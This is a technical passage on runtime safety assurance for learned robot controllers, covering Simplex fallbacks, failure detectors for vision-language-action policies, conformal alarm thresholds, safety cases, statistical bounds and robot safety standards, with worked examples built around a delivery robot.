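Gazebo added wheel slip, sensor noise and a satellite position only once per second. The real robot added everything else that the equations leave out. In both cases, the team had to make the decision module predict further ahead:

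| Prediction | Largest deviation in Gazebo | Largest deviation of the real robot | Real robot: violations and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.89 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 |

The figures for the real robot combine all fallback configurations on circles of three sizes. With ten steps, each fallback alone kept the robot's deviation within 0.94 metres. Switching between the two stayed within the limit in Gazebo, where the largest deviation was 0.894 metres, but on the real robot it broke the limit on two of the three circles, with deviations of 1.04 and 1.11 metres. These violations occurred when the decision module went directly to the faster fallback. With fifteen steps, no configuration broke the limit, though judging how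 much the 70 successful interventions prove requires statistical analysis.

These results contradict the premise that the model bounds where the next command can take the robot. In the model's equations, the robot changes speed and turning rate instantly. A real robot has inertia, its motors respond late and its wheels slip, so it keeps moving outwards after the fallback commands a turn. It may therefore leave the certified region, and no proof covers its behaviour outside that region.

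A longer prediction helps because the fallback takes over earlier. A robot that holds a heading 30 degrees off course at 1 m/s drifts 2.5 centimetres in one control period, 25 in ten and 37.5 in fifteen. The extra distance is a safety margin for everything missing from the model. The team chose the number of steps through tests rather than deriving it from a proof, so fifteen might be too few on ice or with a heavier parcel. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, treat thresholds of this kind as empirical evidence that complements formal guarantees but does not replace them. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the proofs, so that engineers could calculate the margin instead of tuning it.

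The proofs also depend on a correct estimate of the path's curvature. On the real robot, the decision module fitted a circle to up to 61 waypoints. Using such a long stretch smooths out noise, but it can make a sharp corner look gentler than it is, so that the module uses a region that is too large. The fallback also took over unnecessarily for one control period when ROS 2 replanned the path and caused a jump in curvature.

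Safety filters have the same difficulty with real machines. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a filter with a learned barrier on a wheeled robot among ten cylindrical obstacles. Its guarantee requires, among other things, stationary obstacles, an accurate model and complete knowledge of the robot's state. During the experiment, the barrier value briefly became negative, which means the robot had left the safe set. The robot did not hit anything because the safe set included an extra physical margin. The filter then brought the value back above zero.

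### A network trained on human driving

In the final experiment, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network as the main controller. They trained it by behavioural cloning, so it learned to imitate the recorded actions of a person who drove the robot by remote control. They chose a prediction of twelve steps because ten had proved too few.

The robot drove an urban test track three times and never strayed more than 0.411 metres. The fallbacks took over three times in total, for 1.05 seconds at most, in the last sharp bend. These figures leave out the start and end of the track, where breaks in the path triggered extra interventions.

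The experiment shows that the decision module can let a reasonably good network keep control for most of a drive. It provides less evidence of protection from a bad network, because the network rarely came close to the edge of the region. The reversed steering commands were a harder test, but they represent only one kind of fault. A few drives can't confirm the argument's conclusion that the system is safe for every possible command, so confidence in that conclusion has to come from the argument's premises.

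### When the robot's position is wrong

The decision module, the fallback and most filters use an estimate of the robot's state. In the earlier bakery example, the localisation node estimated that the robot was 0.3 metres to the right of its path when it was 1.2 metres to the right. A Simplex decision module would have left the network in control because this estimate was well inside the safe region.

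Switching to the fallback would not have helped either, because it would have used the same estimate. It would have steered the robot 0.3 metres to the left, leaving it still 0.9 metres from its path. With a larger error, the fallback could keep the robot in the road while every check passed.

Desai and colleagues explicitly assume that the state estimate is accurate within known bounds. Jäger and colleagues describe no independent measurement of the real robot's position during its drives. If the deviations were calculated from the robot's own localisation, a localisation error could have hidden a violation. An external camera, like the one on a tripod in the bakery example, would reveal such a violation.

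Rober and colleagues show that this weakness can cause a collision. They tested a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on an obstacle course where its position estimate drifted. With a standard barrier filter, which treated the estimate as the true position, the robot hit an obstacle.

If engineers know the maximum error, they can make the filter more cautious. Suppose the delivery robot measures 1.2 metres to an obstacle and may be wrong by up to 20 centimetres. The filter should then assume a distance of one metre, so *b* is 0.5 metres and the speed limit falls from 0.7 to 0.5 m/s.

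Steering is harder. If the robot may be slightly to the left or right of a lamp post's centre, no single turn works for every possible position. A filter that requires one becomes far too cautious, while a filter that uses only the estimated position plus a margin tends to allow collisions as the estimation error grows.

Rober and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their filter takes the worst case over all possible positions for the part of the condition that does not depend on the chosen command, and uses the estimated position for the rest. A quick calculation afterwards can show that the chosen command is safe for every possible position. If the calculation fails, the command may still be safe, but is not guaranteed to be.

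For the Go2, a neural network replaced the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious. With this filter, the robot crossed the course without a collision. This version has no formal guarantee, and its protection again relies partly on a learned component.

All these methods need a bound on the error, which is hard to give in cases like the bakery example. An error of 10 centimetres would reduce the delivery robot's usable limit from 1 metre to 90 centimetres, but an error of 90 centimetres would reduce it to 10, and the robot could hardly drive. Engineers therefore need a way to detect large errors, such as a second position estimate from a different sensor. If the two estimates disagree, the robot needs a fallback that works without a position, such as stopping using only the laser scanner. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) is part of a line of work that extends the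 architecture from control to perception, where errors like the one in the bakery arise.

### When the fallback takes over too late

SOTER, by Desai and colleagues, is an earlier Simplex framework for robots. Programmers declare a main controller, a fallback and a safety property, and a compiler generates the decision module as code that can run on ROS. The module checks every command the main controller could give, rather than its current command, and switches to the fallback if any of them could break the property within two decision periods. This is more cautious than predicting the effect of one command, but the engineer needs to know only the range of possible commands.

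SOTER checks two periods ahead because danger may arise just after a check. The decision module detects it one period later, and the fallback may need up to another period to act. In two periods, the delivery robot can travel 15 centimetres if each period is 50 milliseconds, or 1.5 metres if each is half a second. With the longer period, the network would almost never be in control, because some possible command could always take the robot past its limit.

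SOTER switches back to the main controller when the robot reaches a state from which no command could break the property within the next two periods, so the fallback is in control for only a small part of the journey. In one test, a drone completed a course in 14 seconds with SOTER, compared with 24 seconds using only the fallback and 10 seconds using only the main controller, which could cause collisions.

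Desai and colleagues proved that the robot always satisfies the property if every part meets its conditions, including that the fallback runs at least once in each period. They then flew a simulated drone about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. On 109 occasions, a fallback took control and prevented a possible failure, and the main controllers were in control for more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer had not run the fallback in time.

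The crashes are consistent with the proof, because the software broke one of the proof's conditions, but they show how easily this happens on an ordinary operating system. If the 34 crashes are in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, as the description suggests, the fallback was late in almost a quarter of the emergencies. The team expected a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when a program runs, to prevent such crashes, but did not test this.

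The decision module need not cause much delay. On the real robot of Jäger and colleagues, 81,749 decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds, because the reachability analysis ran beforehand. These measurements exclude the time a position estimate takes to reach the decision module and the time a command takes to reach the motors. The longest measured time is also not a guaranteed maximum, and the team calls for a formal timing analysis.

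Sha also lists protection from the main controller's faults as a condition. If the network and the fallback share a processor, a fault that makes the network use all the computing time also delays the fallback. On the delivery robot, engineers could reserve a processor core for the decision module and the fallback, or run them on a separate small computer.

### What a fallback leaves unprotected

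A fallback for the one-metre limit does not account for pedestrians. Protecting against collisions requires a second region and perhaps a second fallback, and the two may conflict.

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes two simulated TurtleBot3 robots that drove around the same small area, each with three monitors. If the robots were about to reach the same place, the fallback made one of them wait. If a robot was about to leave the area, the fallback made it skip to its next destination, and if its battery was low, the fallback sent it to the charging station. These responses can conflict, because a robot cannot wait for another one and drive to its charger at the same time. The team had to choose the order of priority by hand, and put collisions first, then the boundary, then the battery. The proof for a single monitor does not show that this order is right.

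A robot can also satisfy every safety property and still fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated a car whose planner sometimes gave faulty instructions that did not necessarily endanger the car or other traffic, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a forbidden area. A Simplex monitor for driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised this to 73%.

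The improved monitor needed an exact description of the mission: the checkpoints, the forbidden areas and the remaining fuel. An engineer can write a similar description for a delivery, but defining progress is much harder for a learned controller that folds laundry or clears a table. Statistical failure detectors may have to replace written properties for such tasks.

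## Detecting failures of learned policies that have no written specification

An engineer can specify "always within one metre of the path" with one measurable distance and one number, but "fold the towel without damaging it" has no such measure. A towel can take infinitely many shapes, several of which count as folded, and ordinary sensors don't detect a pulled thread. A limit on gripper force and a two-minute deadline would be inadequate substitutes, because a robot could satisfy both by gently rolling the towel into a ball. For such tasks, engineers can use a failure detector, a program built from example runs that gives a running score instead of a verdict on a written property.

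A learned controller is usually called a policy, and many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images, the robot's current state and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs a plan for the next few movements. The robot carries out the first part, then the model makes a new plan from fresh images. Developers take a network already trained on pictures and text and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80–90% on tasks from the training data, but only 30–60% on new ones.

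### Three signs of trouble

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. A neural network turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The detector then measures how far the current embedding is from the embeddings recorded in successful runs. For example, this distance grows when a delivery robot trained in summer drives through snow.

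But an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), two simulated mobile robots tried to close a box whose size differed from those in training. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, and all three embedding-based detectors raised a false alarm in every successful run.

Inconsistency between successive plans is another sign that a policy is failing. Successive plans overlap in time, so a detector can compare what they prescribe for the same moments. If a policy plans to pass a lamp post on the left and half a second later plans to pass it on the right, the robot may be about to hit it. However, two plans may also differ harmlessly, because many policies choose at random between equally good options. The detector therefore samples many plans each time and measures how much their distribution has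 changed.

Engineers can also use recordings of past failures to train a classifier to recognise features that preceded those failures. These features may come from camera images or from values inside the policy's network.

### Sentinel and SAFE

Sentinel, the detector by Agia and colleagues, adds up the changes between successive plans and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. This check misses failures in which the policy consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting the towel in the bin. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from the video so far whether the robot is making progress. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit something. In simulated tests where most failures were of this consistent kind, the plan check alone detected 44% of failures and the two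 checks together detected 93%.

The team also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair, using ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation among sampled plans (baseline) | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Plan consistency | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
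| Sentinel (both checks) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten failures are too few to establish a high detection rate. A detector that catches three in four failures would catch all ten about 6% of the time. The detection times are measured from the start of each run, so they don't show how much warning an operator would get. Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they occur rather than to predict them.

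Sentinel needs only successful runs for calibration, while SAFE also learns from failed ones. Gu and colleagues found that a failing VLA's internal features tended to fall in the same region across tasks. They trained a small network to turn these features into a failure score, so that one detector could cover many tasks, including new ones.

In simulation, on tasks held out of training, SAFE scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time on average. Guessing gives 50%, and the best baseline, which compares features with those of stored runs, averaged 74%. One version of SAFE again scored highest on a real Franka Panda arm, tested on 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In the published examples from this arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. Sampling ten plans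 at a time, as a consistency check might, made the two tested VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

### ReAP and Hide-and-Seek

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to raise an alarm before the robot carries out a bad plan. One part of ReAP scores the current camera images. The other predicts how the first part would represent the scene after the policy's newly planned movements, and scores that prediction. If a gripper is holding a mug correctly but the next movements would tip it over, only the second part has the information to justify an alarm. The second part's accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when the team replaced the planned movements with some from another run of the same task, so it does use the plan.

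The real robot had two AgileX PIPER arms and three cameras, and ran the VLA π0.5. The results below are given in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%.

| Task (policy's success rate) | ReAP | SAFE | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold cloth (60%) | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| Stack plates (75%) | 90% | 89% | 89% |
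| Pick up cubes (50%) | 80% | 68% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 40 runs, so small differences mean little. Cloth folding, the task closest to the towel example, was the hardest for ReAP, and SAFE scored slightly higher on it, using a measure that also rewards early alarms. The team recorded ReAP's alarms without letting them affect the robot. This allowed a fair comparison on identical runs, but it does not show whether stopping or retrying would have helped.

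Balanced accuracy can hide a high false-alarm rate. In one simulated test with the OpenVLA policy, ReAP detected 62 of 75 failures but raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. At the same setting with π0, an earlier version of π0.5, it detected 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms in only 3 of 90 successful runs. An operator can't assume that a detector will have the same false-alarm rate on a different policy.

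The alarms preceded the start of the failure by an average of 8% of the run's length with OpenVLA and about 5% with π0. A failed run lasted 535 video frames, so 8% is about 43 frames. These averages exclude undetected failures, and the team used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in SAFE's training. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and drops it only at the bowl, SAFE's training labels the whole run as a failure, including the good grasp. Hide-and-Seek also starts with one label per run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began, but its training requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one. It then finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score and pushes the average after that point above the average before it.

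The team tested it on a UFactory xArm 6 with π0.5, using four tasks with cubes and four with kitchen objects, and held out one task in each group from training. On the held-out cube task, its balanced accuracy was 91%, compared with 80% for SAFE. On the held-out kitchen task, it reached 97%, compared with 88% for SAFE. SAFE was slightly better on the cube tasks used in training, with 99% compared with 97%.

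In simulation, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the estimated start of the failure, on average by 2–8% of the run's length. On one set of new tasks, SAFE's alarms came after the estimated start, by 27% of the run's length. Each score took about a millisecond to compute, while a vision-language model used as a monitor took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

No experiment has compared ReAP and Hide-and-Seek directly. Both have been compared with SAFE, but those results don't show which is better, because SAFE's accuracy on tasks with cubes ranged from 68% in one laboratory to 99% in the other.

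### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector outputs a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs.

Suppose the towel-folding team records 99 successful runs and notes the highest score in each. It uses the 95th smallest of these scores as the threshold, which leaves four above it. If the robot then completes another successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm at some point during the run is 5%.

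With *n* calibration runs and a target rate *α*, the threshold is the

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. For ten runs and a 5% target, this gives the 11th smallest of ten scores, which does not exist. With ten successful runs, the number Agia and colleagues used for the chair, the lowest rate this method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Scores may rise at delicate moments, such as a grasp, even in a successful run. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek therefore use a threshold that changes over time. They still calibrate it on whole runs, because a separate 5% threshold for each moment would give every run hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm.

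The 5% figure assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Strictly, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This may not hold in the field. If the team calibrates in June with new towels, by December the light may be different, the gripper pads may be worn and customers may use towels of other sizes. An update to the policy can also change every score. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only approximately when they calibrate on some tasks and monitor others, although successful runs had similar scores in both sets of tasks. An operator can check the figure by counting how many successful runs in the field raise an alarm. If 15 of the first 100 do, the team should calibrate again.

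Combining detectors weakens the guarantee. ReAP raises an alarm if either of its parts does, so two parts that each meet a 5% limit may together raise false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. Liu and colleagues' method for estimating thresholds also has no exact guarantee for a limited number of calibration runs. In their OpenVLA test, they set each part to a nominal 15% limit, and the combination raised false alarms in 28% of successful runs.

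The guarantee covers only successful runs and puts no limit on missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. Agia and colleagues point out that a guarantee on detection would need failed runs for calibration as well. Future failures would then have to resemble past ones, which is harder to ensure because robots can fail in so many ways.

A detector that raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs can still be wrong in more than a third of its alarms. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and the detector catches eight of the ten failures. It would also raise an average of 4.5 false alarms in the successful runs, so 4.5 of its 12.5 alarms would be false.

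### Task failure and danger

The difference between safety and task success matters for these detectors too. A robot that drops a cloth on the table fails at its task but endangers nobody and can try again. Another robot may stack every plate correctly while its elbow hits someone reaching across the table.

A detector trained on task outcomes handles the second case badly. Labeling by outcome marks the run as a success, so it enters the training data as a good example. If it enters the calibration set with a high score, it can raise the threshold. An alarm during such a run would count as a false alarm. Operators therefore need to label harm separately from task success.

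*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both task success and unwanted contact on ten simulated tasks in which an arm must pick up an object without disturbing others nearby. Adding a safety filter to π0.5 reduced the average penalty for unwanted contact from 47.8 to 29.0, but the success rate fell from 66% to 49%. In one run, the filter kept turning the gripper away from some bottles next to an onion until time ran out. A failure detector should raise an alarm in that run, even though the robot is avoiding harm. After the policy was retrained using the filter's proposed corrections, it reached 75% success without the filter, with an average penalty of 30.8.

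### When perception is learned too

Formal monitors can also depend on learned components. One of the substitutes for "do not startle pedestrians" was a speed limit of 0.5 m/s within 1.2 metres of a person. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor gets people's positions from an object detector, a neural network that finds them in camera images. If the network misses someone under an umbrella, the monitor receives no position for that person and finds no violation, however fast the robot passes them.

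Checking several images in a row helps less than it would if the misses were independent. With independent misses, a network that misses a person in 10% of images would miss the same person five times in a row only once in 100,000 cases. But if an umbrella caused the first miss, it is likely to cause the others too, because it is in all five images.

The safety filter that Cui and colleagues tested has a similar dependence, because it uses a vision-language model to locate obstacles. They took exact positions from the simulator to keep perception errors out of the corrections used for retraining, but a robot on a pavement has no such source.

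A second sensor offers better protection. The delivery robot could slow down for anything its laser scanner detects within 1.2 metres, whether or not the camera network recognises a person. The team could also run out-of-distribution detection on the camera images and limit the robot to 0.5 m/s whenever they look unlike the object detector's training data. Some familiar objects will still go undetected, and some harmless scenes will slow the robot down, but these false alarms delay it only a little.

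### Combining failure detectors with formal monitors

| | Formal monitor | Failure detector |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A written property and a measurement of everything in it | Successful runs, and for SAFE, ReAP and Hide-and-Seek also failed ones |
| Guarantees | A correct verdict on the trace it receives, if its software is correct | At best, a limit on false alarms while conditions stay the same |
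| Misses | Problems that nobody wrote a property for, and errors in its input | Failures that resemble successful runs, and harm during completed tasks |
| Reports | Which property the robot violated | A score, usually without a cause |

A learned policy is harder to repair when the cause of its failure is unknown. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) proposes tracing a policy's failures back to the training demonstrations that most influenced them, so developers can improve the data.

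Formal monitors and the failure detector can run together and trigger different responses. On the towel-folding robot, formal monitors could check arm speed, gripper force and distance from people, and stop the arm after a violation. The failure detector could trigger milder responses, such as a pause, another attempt or a call to an operator, because many of its alarms will be false. Its scores can also help prevent failures. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, having the robot pick the candidate plan with the lowest failure score raised π0's success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%.

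A formal monitor can also check the response to the detector. If the detector publishes its score on a topic, an engineer can write

G(score > threshold → F[0,0.5] arm paused)

which requires the arm to pause within half a second of an alarm. A second property should limit the age of the latest score, because a detector that has crashed raises no alarms. Neither property can show that the score itself was right.

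None of the four detectors has been confirmed to run under ROS 2. Liu and colleagues ran ReAP live on Evo-RL, a robot-learning framework, with separate processes for the cameras, the policy and arm control.

The work needed to bring these detectors to ROS 2 depends on the data each one uses. ReAP's image-scoring part could run as a node that subscribes to the camera topics, preferably on the computer connected to the cameras. Its predictive part would also need the policy node to publish each plan before the robot carries it out. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek use values from inside the policy's network, so a developer would have to change the policy node or build the detector into it. Sentinel's consistency check would require the policy node to generate a batch of plans each time, which may be too slow for a large VLA on a robot's onboard computer.

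## From monitors and trials to a safety case

A delivery company may have a year of monitor verdicts, several hundred recorded drives and an analysed fallback controller, and still not know whether its robot is safe enough to drive without an operator beside it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole robot into smaller claims and links each to evidence. Zheng and colleagues argue that assurance has to cover the whole system, because good benchmark results for one model do not show that the whole robot behaves correctly.

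### A safety case for the delivery robot

Suppose the company claims that the robot is acceptably safe to deliver parcels along one street without an operator accompanying it. "Acceptably safe" needs a definition, such as at most one serious injury per million hours of driving. Engineers cannot determine that limit by studying the robot, because it depends on what the public and the authorities will tolerate.

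The claim applies only within operating limits, which here are a surveyed 100-metre stretch of pavement without crossings, dry daylight, a top speed of 1 m/s, a parcel of at most ten kilograms, and listed versions of all software.

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Link that rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives into the road | Its whole body stays on the pavement, whatever the network commands | Analysis of the fallback, tests with reversed steering, monitor on *e* | The test surface had about as much grip as this pavement |
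| It hits a person | It stops before contact | Certified laser scanner, braking tests with mannequins | Nobody steps out closer than its stopping distance |
| Its position estimate is wrong | A second sensor reveals errors above 10 cm, and the robot stops | Replay of the bakery recording, injected position errors | The two sensors rarely fail together |
| It blocks the pavement | It pulls over and leaves room for a wheelchair | Trials at busy times | It can usually still move after a fault |
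| A monitor fails silently | The robot cannot drive without a working monitor | Property on the age of the last verdict, a false position injected before each shift | The daily test covers the likely faults |

Writing the links down can expose mistakes. In a first draft, the company might use the one-metre limit for the hazard of entering the road, even though the sub-claim covers the robot's whole body and so requires a limit of 70 centimetres on a two-metre pavement. In the real-robot tests by Jäger and colleagues, the largest deviation with a fifteen-step prediction was 68 centimetres. That is well within one metre, but leaves only two centimetres for localisation errors under the 70-centimetre limit. The company would have to repeat the tests at a lower speed or choose a street with a wider pavement.

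The links in the last column may all be true, but the evidence beside them does not establish that. A reviewer should start with these links and ask what observation would show each one to be false. The list of hazards is also a judgement, because no test can show that it is complete.

### What failure-free runs show

Suppose each delivery fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* deliveries in a row succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

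(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 deliveries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. At 1%, a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would average ten failures a day.

The same formula gives the length of a trial stage. If the company will accept a failure rate of up to 5% while an operator walks beside the robot, it needs about 60 clean runs before the next stage. A run does not count as clean if the operator had to press the stop button.

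The bound on failures per hour is about three divided by the number of failure-free hours. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. A hundred robots each driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Jäger and colleagues recorded 70 fallback interventions without a violation at the fifteen-step setting, which gives an upper bound of about 4.2% on the violation rate per intervention. The tests used reversed steering on circular tracks, so this is not a bound per delivery on a pavement. Only 24 of the 70 interventions tested switching between both fallbacks, as in the later urban drives, and the bound for those alone is about 12%. The urban drives also used twelve steps, a setting that the published circular-track results do not include.

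The interventions were probably not independent either. The team injected several faults in each configuration, so many interventions shared the same surface, tyres and calibration. If the outcome depended on grip and the ground was dry throughout, the 70 successes are little evidence that interventions would work on wet ground.

Simulation can supply far more runs, but the formula then gives a bound only for the simulator. In the ideal model, all 4,000 runs with a one-step prediction stayed within the limit, which gives an upper bound of 0.075% on the violation rate. On the real robot, the same setting led to violations in 27 of 48 interventions.

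The 3/*n* bound ignores engineering knowledge, yet a robot with a proven fallback seems to warrant more confidence after 70 clean interventions than one nobody has analysed. A Bayesian analysis can include such knowledge as a starting estimate and may then require fewer runs. But the starting estimate is a judgement too, and the safety case should mark it as one.

### When the route, weather or software changes

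The bound assumes that future runs resemble past ones. If 30 of the 300 clean deliveries were in rain, the bound for rain is about 10%, and summer deliveries give no bound for ice.

After a change, the company has to decide which evidence still applies:

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New street | Software tests, fallback analysis for bends of the same sharpness | Localisation drives, survey of hazards |
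| Rain or ice | Checks of the monitor's logic | Braking, laser readings, recoveries by the fallback |
| New localisation software | Recorded scans, for replay | Every result that relied on the robot's own position |
| Retrained steering network | Recoveries by the fallback, if timing is unchanged | How often the fallback has to take over, task success |
| New ROS 2 release | Written properties | Message delivery, callback order, delays |

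The argument that the fallback can recover from every state in its region still holds after the network is retrained, because it does not depend on the network. But retraining can change how often the fallback is needed. Suppose the old network needed it once every 100 hours and the new one needs it every hour. With a failure probability of up to 4.2% per intervention, the upper bound on violations rises from one in about 2,400 hours to one in 24 hours. A larger network may also leave less processor time for the fallback.

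Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning specifications and updating them along with the model, its training data, the operating conditions and the evidence from operation. For the delivery robot, each trial record would list the exact software, map and network used. Engineers could then find every claim that depends on the old localisation node before installing a new one.

### Near misses

The tests by Jäger and colleagues show the value of recording distances as well as counting violations. With a ten-step prediction, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 129 interventions (2.3%). At that rate, a robot would get through 70 interventions without a violation about 19% of the time, so the count alone is only weak evidence that fifteen steps are better than ten. The distances are stronger evidence, because the largest deviation fell from 1.11 to 0.68 metres.

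Engineers can also predict rare failures by extrapolating from near misses, but the prediction holds only if the pattern continues beyond the observed data. Suppose that in 10,000 deliveries the robot strays more than 50 centimetres 1,000 times, more than 60 centimetres 100 times and more than 70 centimetres ten times, but never a full metre. Each extra ten centimetres makes a deviation ten times rarer, so the robot would stray a full metre about once in a million deliveries. The 3/*n* formula gives an upper bound of 300 in a million.

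The lower figure holds only if the pattern continues. This is plausible for drift caused by wheel slip, which grows gradually, but the pattern fails for sudden localisation errors like the one outside the bakery, which left no near miss in the monitor's record. Near misses can show that a risk is growing or that one version steers better than another, but they cannot show that failures that give no warning are rare.

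A fall in near misses can also be misleading, because fewer people may have been on the street or the monitor may have stopped receiving positions. The company should report near misses per hour of working monitor time, together with conditions such as the number of people on the street.

### Does a monitor multiply safety?

Suppose the controller fails dangerously in one delivery in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 such failures. Multiplying the two suggests one unhandled failure in 100,000 deliveries. The correct formula is

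P(unhandled failure) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the controller failed)

and the second factor is often much larger than the monitor's average miss rate. If 10% of controller failures come from localisation errors that also deceive the monitor, the monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% in total. The result is one unhandled failure in about 9,200 deliveries, roughly eleven times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. Even a monitor that caught every other failure would improve this only to one in 10,000.

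Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both the main system and its protection. A shared computer can cause one, as in the SOTER drone crashes, and so can a shared sensor, as in the bakery example.

Shared assumptions are harder to find. Suppose the controller and the monitor run on separate computers with separate position sensors, but both take the planned path from the same map. If roadworks moved the kerb 40 centimetres after the map was made, both will calculate *e* correctly and the robot will still drive too close to the road. Two teams writing programs independently can also make the same mistake if they start from the same requirement.

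For every hazard, the safety case should therefore list any power supply, processor, network, sensor, map, clock or requirement that the controller and its protection share. Fault injection can test some of these shared dependencies. If engineers shift the map by 40 centimetres and neither the controller nor its protection reacts, they have found a common cause of failure that more monitoring based on the same map will not remove.

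### Certified safety hardware

A robot's most important safety functions, such as stopping for a person, usually run on separate hardware. A typical safety laser scanner has its own processor, checks itself for faults, and is designed to stop the robot if it fails. Its two output channels can stop the motors without going through ROS.

One reason is the three-million-hour problem. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts safety functions into performance levels from *a* to *e*. Level *d* allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. No manufacturer can show this by test-driving each new robot. Engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, the number of channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect, and they follow strict rules for the software. This works for a small device with a fixed task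 but is much harder for a ROS 2 robot on an ordinary Linux computer, where dozens of nodes compete for processor time and developers update the software every few weeks.

Separation also limits how much changes affect the safety case. If the scanner can stop the robot whatever the ROS computer commands, the part of the safety case that relies on the scanner remains largely intact after a new navigation release, provided the robot's speed, weight and brakes stay the same.

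But certifying a device does not certify every use of it. A scanner that measures in a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the ground can work as certified and still miss a ladder carried at waist height. It also cannot detect where the pavement ends, so it cannot enforce the limit on *e*. Unless the company adds a certified sensor for the kerb, the claim that the robot stays off the road depends on the ROS side, where the evidence is weaker.

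A ROS 2 monitor is still useful. It can slow the robot down early, so that the scanner rarely has to force a hard stop. It can also check rules that the scanner cannot, such as keeping the arm folded during a drive. Finally, it can check the safety case's assumptions that the speed is below 1 m/s, the position is recent, and the robot is on its surveyed street. The company can use the monitor's verdicts as evidence, but should not claim level *d* reliability for them.

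### Standards for different robots

Standards are usually voluntary, but they offer manufacturers an accepted way to show that a robot is safe.

The two parts of ISO 10218:2025, published in February 2025, cover industrial robots, such as an arm in a parcel depot, and the applications and cells built around them. They do not cover robots that provide a service to the public, such as delivery robots. They set requirements for safety functions such as protective stops but include no separate route for approving functions learned from data.

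ISO 13482:2014 covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, and excludes machines that travel faster than 20 km/h. A delivery robot resembles a mobile servant robot, but the standard was not written for long journeys on public pavements. The standard addresses hazards from wrong autonomous decisions but gives no detailed method for assessing a neural network. ISO has since worked on a successor that covers service robots in general.

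UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is closest to the approach described here. It concerns autonomous products, mainly road vehicles without a human driver, and requires a safety case instead of a fixed number of test miles. It covers machine learning explicitly, including training and test data. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. A monitor's record of how often the fallback takes over could serve as one.

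### The EU Machinery Regulation

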